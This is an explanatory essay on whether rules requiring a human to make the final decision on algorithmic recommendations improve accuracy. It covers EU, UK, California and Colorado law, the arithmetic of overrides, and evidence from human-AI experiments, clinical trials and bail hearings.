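# Does requiring a human final decision improve algorithmic decisions or entrench them?

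## What does a rule requiring a human final decision demand?

Under a human final decision requirement, an algorithm may inform a decision about someone, but a person must make it. Legislators, courts and agencies have applied such rules to sentencing, welfare, child protection, policing, hiring and dismissal. Some rules require only a signature, while others require the organisation to be able to show that whoever signed had looked at other evidence, had time to do so and was free to disagree with the algorithm.

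A benefits office might use an algorithm to check claims for housing support. The algorithm gives each claim a *score*, a numerical estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold the office has chosen, the system issues a *recommendation* to stop the payment and open an investigation. A caseworker, the *reviewer*, sees the score and the recommendation and has to decide. If she keeps the payment running against the recommendation, her decision is an *override*.

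*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft for organisations that include people in automated decisions, gives the example of an algorithm that may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud where a person would quickly recognise a typing error. An algorithm may likewise misread an empty address field when a claimant has a protected address. A human reviewer could catch both mistakes, but she may have forty flagged claims to clear by noon, no access to the original form and a manager who asks her to explain every override. She may then sign the letter that stops the payment, leaving the mistake uncorrected even though a human made the final decision.

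Supporters of the requirement expect the reviewer to correct the system's errors. Critics expect the requirement to entrench the system's decisions, and add that it does harm of its own because having a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable. They argue that claimants, courts and the press hear that a person decided, and the office goes on using the tool. Legislators require a human decision partly to reassure people who fear being judged by AI. If that fear is out of proportion to the danger, or is about the wrong danger, a rule that calms it may leave the errors uncorrected.

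The caseworker's place in the process also matters. In the office as described, no payment stops until she confirms, so she is *in the loop*. If the system instead stopped flagged payments at midnight unless a caseworker stepped in first, she would be *on the loop*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. By their counterfactual test, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to a decision by default and she can prevent or change the result. An influential scale of automation places the two next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if they differed only slightly in degree. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind at that step. If the caseworker were ill one day, no payments would stop under the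 first arrangement, while all the flagged ones would stop under the second.

On this test, a caseworker who must sign off on a decision is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. Baum and Laux treat her position in the process as separate from how she thinks, since two people in the same position may differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or from its output. Early rules on automated decisions dealt mostly with position, but much of what legislators and regulators have added since concerns independence, which is far harder to observe.

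### Three kinds of requirement

The widest survey of these rules in government is Green's (2022) *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were guidance from public bodies. The other ten concerned two disputed uses of risk assessment in the United States: the scores that judges and corrections staff see in criminal cases, and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Green sorted the documents into three groups by their central principle.

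Twenty laws and bills restrict *solely automated decisions*, meaning decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Those from Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while those from Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but give the people affected some protection. Twelve of the twenty include an explicit right to human intervention afterwards, which lets people ask for a person to review an automated decision. The benefits office falls outside these restrictions as long as it keeps the caseworker, unless a court or regulator examines what she actually does.

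Another fourteen documents insist on human discretion. They assume that the algorithm advises, and they aim to keep the person free to depart from its advice. One is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires a person to make the final decision when a federal decision has a high or very high impact. Allegheny County assures the public that its supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, advises staff to use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. Courts have relied on the same freedom, notably the Wisconsin Supreme Court when it allowed COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*.

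All ten of the documents on American risk assessments fall into this group, and only one of the other four is a law. Much of the count of fourteen therefore comes from Green's decision to search for papers about those tools, and the three counts do not represent shares of the world's legislation. The group does show that public bodies tend to stress discretion, as do the developers and users of contested tools, who have a reason to say that the tools decide nothing.

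The remaining seven documents, two laws or bills and five pieces of guidance, require that human involvement be "meaningful". This requirement is meant to stop organisations from escaping a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing. A Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, warned that a decision does not fall outside the restriction merely because someone has "rubber-stamped" it.

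None of the seven contains a precise definition of the word. Green, who doubts that people can reliably do what these policies require and argues that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms, nevertheless extracts three components from them:

- The reviewer must be able to disagree. That takes both the competence to see that a recommendation is wrong and the authority to override it.
- The reviewer must understand how the algorithm works and how it reached its output, which is why several of the documents also call for explanations and transparency.
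- The reviewer must not depend on the algorithm. She has to weigh its output together with everything else that bears on the case.

An outsider can check some of this more easily than the rest. A regulator could read the office rules to see whether the caseworker has authority to keep a payment running, and a test could measure whether she understands the score. But at best only she knows whether she leaned on the score in a given case, and a person who has just seen the number 82 beside a claim may not be able to tell how she would have judged it otherwise. The more recent laws are largely attempts to deal with this reliance on the score.

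### The law in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the model for most restrictions of this type. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must offer human intervention on request.

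Human involvement before a decision keeps Article 22 from applying, while human involvement afterwards is a remedy for the person affected. The first role tempts organisations to place an employee between the algorithm and the decision letter, because this seems an easy way to avoid the article. In guidelines quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, European data protection authorities state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that its oversight of the decision must be more than "a token gesture".

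The Dutch draft goes further than the guidelines in describing real intervention. Reviewers should consider all data relevant to the decision, which may be more than the algorithm has processed, and should be able to add factors of their own. If they cannot do so, the decision may still count as solely automated even though a person made it. Organisations should find out whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct or disregard its data, and on what grounds they may overrule it. The draft also covers workload, timing, authority, training and screen layout. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a reviewer could quickly have learned that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The caseworker with forty claims and no access to the original forms would fall short on most of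 these points.

The same draft warns that more discretion is not always an improvement, because human reviewers have biases that an algorithm may lack and can struggle to weigh many factors at once. It also warns that an organisation may become so absorbed in arranging the review that it overlooks a larger problem: the decision is unethical in itself or should not involve an algorithm.

Another way around Article 22 was to split the work between two organisations. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the result to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency about her score, and it told her only in outline how its scoring worked. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and that its customers made the decisions. The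 Court held, as Baum and Laux note, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The condition is that the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into the contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap, because the applicant would be entitled to an explanation only from the lender, which would not have the information to give one.

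This is a considerable change for rules on human decisions. If the benefits office bought its fraud scores from a company and its caseworkers followed them in nearly every case, the legally relevant decision might have happened before any caseworker opened the file, and her signature at the end would not change that. The ruling does not specify how strongly someone has to draw on a score, and neither "strongly" nor "meaningful" has a numerical threshold.

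The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes another approach. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Its stated aim is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". According to Crick's summary of Article 14 in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the people who oversee such a system should be aware of its limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. They should also be able to disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. The duty falls primarily on the company that provides the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it.

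Article 22 of the GDPR, as lawyers widely read it, requires a person to make each decision it covers before the decision takes effect. On Baum and Laux's analysis, Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a working way to stop the system and a person who is prepared and able to use it, though readers often take it to require a person to make each decision. The Act comes closest to that requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where in general at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A benefits office could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a system that stops payments automatically while a supervisor watches, and still violate Article 22 because nobody made the individual decisions.

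Article 14 is not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as benefits tools, to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Until the duties apply, a European claimant's protection against an unreviewed fraud flag rests mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

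Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" previously appeared only in regulators' guidance. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also loosened the rule by limiting the general prohibition mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Article 22C, in force since February 2026, sets out safeguards for solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British claimant may therefore be guaranteed human involvement only after her payment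 has stopped, and only if she asks for it.

In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that human involvement does not become meaningful simply because an organisation has given a person a place in the process. According to Crick, a computer scientist who advises a British government department and was writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and changes no law, but it shows how far opinion has moved, since the committee treats as insufficient what many of the older rules require.

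### California and Colorado

American states have specified what the reviewer must do in more detail than Europe has. Two sets of rules in California use the same idea in different ways.

The first is a set of regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, which take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on what they find. These requirements nearly match the three components that Green found scattered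 through guidance documents. A business whose reviewers meet them does not have to offer customers the notices, opt-outs and appeals that the regulations otherwise require.

The second is Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. It makes human review a duty. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, describes its requirements. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies on one *primarily* must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the output with supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, work samples, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer must set the output aside if the reviewer finds no such support or concludes that the output is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the employer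 then disciplines or dismisses the worker, it must give them written notice that the decision was based mainly on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output.

Because SB 947 uses the verb "corroborate", an output cannot be used unless someone finds support for it, whereas a freedom to override leaves the recommendation standing unless someone objects. The practice lawmakers had in mind is old. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US labour board about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore and said the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity automatically, "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and pointed out that supervisors could override the process. In the terms used above, its supervisors held a switch, while SB 947 would require a gate that opens only with support from outside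 the system.

How much this protects workers will depend on where the supporting information comes from. If a manager's evaluation quotes the system's productivity figures, the employer would be corroborating the system's output with data from the same system. Enforcement is also modest, since penalties reach only 500 dollars per violation and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring a case. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, objecting that its notification requirements were unfocused, and the version he signed no longer requires employers to tell workers in advance which systems they use.

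Colorado has gone the furthest. Its General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect, and applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The Act covers an organisation that uses a tool (the "deployer") when the tool's output "materially influences" a decision. This means that the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Having a human reviewer does not exempt a tool, because a score that a person reads and takes into account is an ordinary case of material influence.

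If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within thirty days what part the tool played. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft of the implementing rules, also required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful applicant that the automated score counted equally with her interviewers' scores.

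The affected person may then ask for "meaningful human review". Unlike the older documents, the Act defines what this means. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. But the Act broadly qualifies the deployer's duty, requiring the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

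A further limit affects the opening example. The Colorado General Assembly's list of covered decisions includes those on public benefits, such as eligibility and renewal, but the Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". A tool that predicts eligibility for benefits would be covered, while one that flags fraud might well not be, although a stopped payment costs the claimant the same in either case. California's privacy regulations apply to businesses and do not cover public benefits.

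The second condition of material influence, that the output affected the outcome, is hard to prove. A deployer can nearly always claim that its reviewer would have reached the same decision anyway, and a rejected applicant cannot show otherwise. In August the state's attorney general opened a consultation on two candidate standards through the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, reported that both would presume material influence unless the deployer rebutted it, and that they differed mainly in how hard the rebuttal would be. Business groups disliked the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that a decision which matches an output need not have been caused by it. That is correct, since a good reviewer and a good algorithm will often agree. But agreement does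 not show that the reviewer decided independently either, and only the reviewer's employer is able to collect evidence on the matter.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026 and kept the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which the presumption arises whenever a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut it, the deployer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary for that review, and had the required authority and expertise.

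In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead relies on the tool's ranking alone and picks whoever came first, the employer has no such evidence. If a rejected candidate asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. Staney, who writes for recruiters, doubts that many hiring teams could produce the evidence needed to rebut the presumption today, because they have tracked how fast recruiters work through a list but never how they chose.

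A successful rebuttal takes a tool outside the Act, and a failed one brings duties of notice and review, but neither outcome shows whether the decision was fair or correct. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and deployers have 60 days to cure a violation. As of December 2026, the rules have been adopted but are not yet final, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

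Even so, rules like Colorado's demand much more than a plain reading of Article 22, which required the benefits office only to point to a caseworker. A comparable organisation under the newer rules would have to document the caseworker's time, her sources and her freedom to disagree. The evidence that can rebut the presumption also includes a decision "not consistent with" the tool's output. An override therefore counts as evidence of independence whether or not it is right, so a manager who rejects a sound recommendation on a hunch supplies the same proof as one who catches an error.

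## When does the power to override make decisions more accurate?

Colorado's rules treat an override as evidence that the reviewer decided independently. The effect of overrides on accuracy depends on how often the algorithm was wrong in the cases the reviewer overrode. An office can't determine this from the number of overrides alone, although counting them is far easier than finding out which ones were right.

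The relevant comparison is with an office that follows every recommendation. Suppose the decision is yes or no, so that whenever the algorithm is wrong, the opposite answer is right. The reviewer overrides a share *r* of all cases, and the algorithm was wrong in a share *q* of those. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, which raises accuracy by *rq* in total. Overriding a right one loses a correct decision, which lowers accuracy by *r*(1 − *q*). The overall change is

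*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if *q* is greater than one half. The share of cases she overrides affects only the size of the gain or loss.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version. Their condition, which they call Human Correction, is that the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right when the final decision follows the person's answer instead of the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. Then the pair outperforms each of them working alone if and only if this condition holds.

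When an algorithm is good, it is hard for a person to be right in half of their overrides. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and a caseworker overrides 120 of its recommendations. If she picks them at random, she will correct about 12 errors and reverse about 108 correct recommendations, leaving about 804 correct decisions instead of 900. To break even, she needs 60 of her 120 overrides to correct real errors, which is five times the error rate among all the claims.

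At the break-even point, the caseworker has overridden 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 60 of the 900 right ones, so she is nine times as likely to override a recommendation if it is wrong. A caseworker who was only five times as likely to do so would lower the office's accuracy, even though she had a real ability to spot errors.

If the algorithm is right 98% of the time, half of her overrides must still correct real errors for her to break even, and that is now 25 times the algorithm's error rate. With 120 overrides she cannot reach that share, because there are only 20 errors to find. Even if she caught every one, her other 100 overrides would reverse correct decisions, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%. A reviewer who keeps overriding at the same rate while the algorithm improves will eventually reduce accuracy, however skilled she is.

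Overrides are even harder to get right when a decision has more than two possible answers. A doctor who correctly rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

### When one error does more harm than the other

Accuracy counts every error equally, which few people would accept in a benefits office. Stopping an honest claimant's payment can cost her the rent, while paying a dishonest one costs the office some money. Let *F* be the harm of a wrongful refusal and *G* the harm of a wrongful grant. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, she prevents a harm of *F* if the algorithm was wrong and causes a harm of *G* if it was right. On average, reversals reduce harm if *qF* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, which means that

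*q* > *G*/(*F* + *G*).

If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful grant, the threshold for reversing a refusal is a one in five chance that it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer reverses 100 refusals, of which 30 were wrong. She prevents 30 wrongful refusals but causes 70 wrongful grants, so the office makes 40 more errors than it would have made without her. Although this lowers accuracy, it reduces harm, because the wrongful refusals would have done 120*G* of harm and the wrongful grants do 70*G*, where *G* is the harm of one wrongful grant.

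By the same values, a reviewer who turns a recommended grant into a refusal must meet a much stricter standard and be right more than four times out of five. An office that holds these values should therefore make it easy for caseworkers to keep a payment running and require strong evidence before they stop one that the algorithm would have let through, instead of giving them the same freedom to override in both directions.

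Unequal harm justifies a reviewer only if she can tell wrongful refusals from the rest. If more than a fifth of the algorithm's refusals were wrong, reversing refusals at random would also reduce harm, and the office could do better still by raising the score at which it stops payments. Somebody also has to decide that *F* is four times *G*, because the formula does not determine that ratio.

### What experiments have found

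*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on whether reviewers meet the condition. The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input, the arrangement the laws require.

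The researchers distinguished *augmentation*, in which a person with an algorithm does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the two together do better than either alone. A legislature deciding whether to give caseworkers a tool would want to know about augmentation. If the tool is more accurate than the caseworkers, a legislature deciding whether to require a caseworker to make the final decision needs evidence of synergy, since otherwise the tool would make fewer errors on its own.

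Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to compare experiments that measured different things. It is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary, with a correction for small samples. The pooled *g* for augmentation, which compares people with AI to people without it, was +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The pooled *g* for synergy, which compares the combination to whichever of the two was better alone, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did worse on average.

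In tasks where participants chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does, synergy was −0.27. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, though with only 34 results this could have been chance. The largest difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

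Two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, show this split. Participants saw an AI's prediction, then either judged whether a hotel review was fake or identified the bird in a photograph. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

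The AI made the same share of errors in both tasks, so the difference came from how well people could find them. To gain 17 points on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. On the hotel reviews, their overrides lowered accuracy overall, though their choice of which predictions to override may still have been better than random. For example, if participants overrode a fifth of the predictions, a loss of four points would mean that the AI was wrong in 40% of those cases. That is well above its overall error rate of 27%, but too low for the overrides to improve accuracy.

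Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. If so, this would weaken the case for requiring a human final decision, because offices tend to buy an algorithm when they believe it outperforms their staff. But this is a hypothesis about why the results differ, and they did not test it in the meta-analysis.

There are good reasons not to apply these averages directly to a benefits office. The search ended in June 2023, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about current language models. Most researchers used their own experimental platforms and materials, according to the meta-analysis's preprint, and their tasks may not resemble how AI is used at work. The participants judging birds had a picture and a prediction, whereas a caseworker may be able to phone the claimant and learn about the typing error. Giving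 people information that the algorithm lacks is an obvious way to raise *q*, and neither of Cabrera's tasks did this.

The results also varied widely. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling noise (the *I*² statistic). The average of −0.23 therefore includes some combinations that did very well and others that did very badly, and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of the difference.

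The age of the studies now matters less than it did. In October 2026 the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was +0.53 and synergy −0.35, a similar pattern to before. The synergy figure comes from only the 171 results that include a test of the AI alone, and removing outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, but a second AI system re-examined the data from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

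### Clinicians who overrule AI

A pooled effect doesn't show how often overrides were right, but this can be worked out from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report for seven clinical datasets. In each dataset, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. Some of the studies used a real AI tool and others a simulated one. The last column below gives *q*, the share of overrides in which the AI had been wrong, calculated from those counts.

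| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 45% |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 69% |
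| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

In the four tasks where fewer than half of the overrides were right, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than either the AI or clinicians alone. Algebra guarantees this link between the share of correct overrides and whether clinicians with AI beat the AI, but it doesn't determine which tasks fall on which side. The split here matches the meta-analysis, since the AI alone did better than clinicians alone in those four tasks, while clinicians were at least slightly better in the other three.

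Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that, in the four tasks that showed losses, clinicians were too reluctant to change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 66% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in only 14% of cases. Reluctance fits these counts better than the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The clinicians were reluctant perhaps partly because the studies had them commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Critics of human oversight usually worry about reviewers who approve everything, but reviewers can also lower accuracy by trusting their own judgment too much.

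Trials with language models have found something similar. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, written cases to diagnose. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, and those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Participants corrected only 85 of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and the model was right. Wrong suggestions led them to change a right answer to a wrong one in just one of 69 initially correct responses.

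Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% once they saw the answer of a system that cites medical sources. The paper's counts imply that the system itself was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher still by copying it. In 92 decisions, only one of the two had been right at first and the physician did not adopt the system's answer. The physician was right in 31 of these, or about a third.

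### Would medicine be more accurate without the physician?

Some doctors and investors have drawn the radical conclusion from such results that AI is likely to do some medical work better alone. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five kinds of cognitive work: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They write that people placed in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

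Their evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and a trial by Goh and colleagues from the same year. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians in the trial worked through complex written cases. The median score was 74% for those with conventional resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The JAMA article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the review to Liu and colleagues, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. The review supports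 only part of the JAMA argument, because finding that teams don't outperform AI is weaker than finding that physicians make its results worse.

The paper makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians, and acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, points out that two of the paper's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check how the studies were selected, though other people ran the trials the paper cites.

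The American Medical Association objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people would not, but their reluctance is not evidence about which arrangement makes fewer mistakes.

A better objection comes from trials in which physicians with AI scored about as well as the AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians using the cases and scoring scheme from Goh's diagnostic trial. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case, then the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they gave their own opinion before seeing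 the AI's and 85% if they saw the AI's first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the physicians' scores with AI.

A second trial by Goh and colleagues looked at treatment decisions, such as when to stop a blood thinner before surgery. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the trial randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and those with it scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Physicians with GPT-4 performed as well as GPT-4 alone, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making, but don't replace it*.

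These two trials show that requiring a physician's decision need not make the AI less accurate, but they don't show that it improves accuracy, which would be the reason to require it on those grounds. The clearest recent case of physicians outperforming AI involves writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, against 65% for text by physicians alone and 53% for unrevised AI text. A physician editing a draft can keep what is good and change the rest, while a reviewer given a yes-or-no recommendation can only accept or reject it.

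A physician who is less accurate than an AI may still have useful knowledge that the AI lacks. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combined human and AI answers were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors. However, the researchers combined the answers themselves, and no physician had the final say. The result suggests that some of the accuracy lost in other studies comes from how people use their power to override rather than from a lack of useful knowledge.

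None of this evidence comes close to settling the question for clinical practice. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten qualifying peer-reviewed studies that compared physicians with and without language models. It estimated a gain of about five points in diagnosis and treatment scores, but the range it predicted for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Trials that use written cases also favour the AI, because even an AI working "alone" in them relies on a person who has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

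Reviewers might also get better with practice, as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues in reply to the first meta-analysis. Few trials could detect such improvement. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A reviewer could learn where the algorithm tends to fail, or she could come to trust it too much or tire of its alerts.

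A reviewer can't learn which of her overrides were right unless she finds out what the correct decision was. Experimenters know the answer in advance, but a caseworker who stops a payment may never hear that the claim was honest, and a judge who detains a defendant cannot see what the defendant would have done if released.

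## What happened when judges could overrule an algorithm?

American bail hearings are the best-studied real setting in which a person can overrule an algorithm, and the two strongest studies of them appear to conflict. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode a risk tool did worse than the tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, following a risk tool alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed.

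A bail decision comes soon after an arrest and largely determines whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, or require money as security, and in some courts can detain him outright. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Bail is unusually convenient to study because the decision has a single legal aim and court records show how released defendants behaved.

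A risk tool uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the chance of misconduct. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status, then converts the totals to two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests. About 16% of defendants received that recommendation, and the tool recommended release for the rest, with or without regular check-ins.

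### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge jails 15 of them. The court later learns how the other 85 behaved, but never how the 15 would have behaved if released. The judge may have jailed the 15 most dangerous people in the group or 15 who would have caused no trouble, and there is no way to tell which from the records of those 15. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which researchers can see outcomes only for some decisions and the person they are studying chose which ones.

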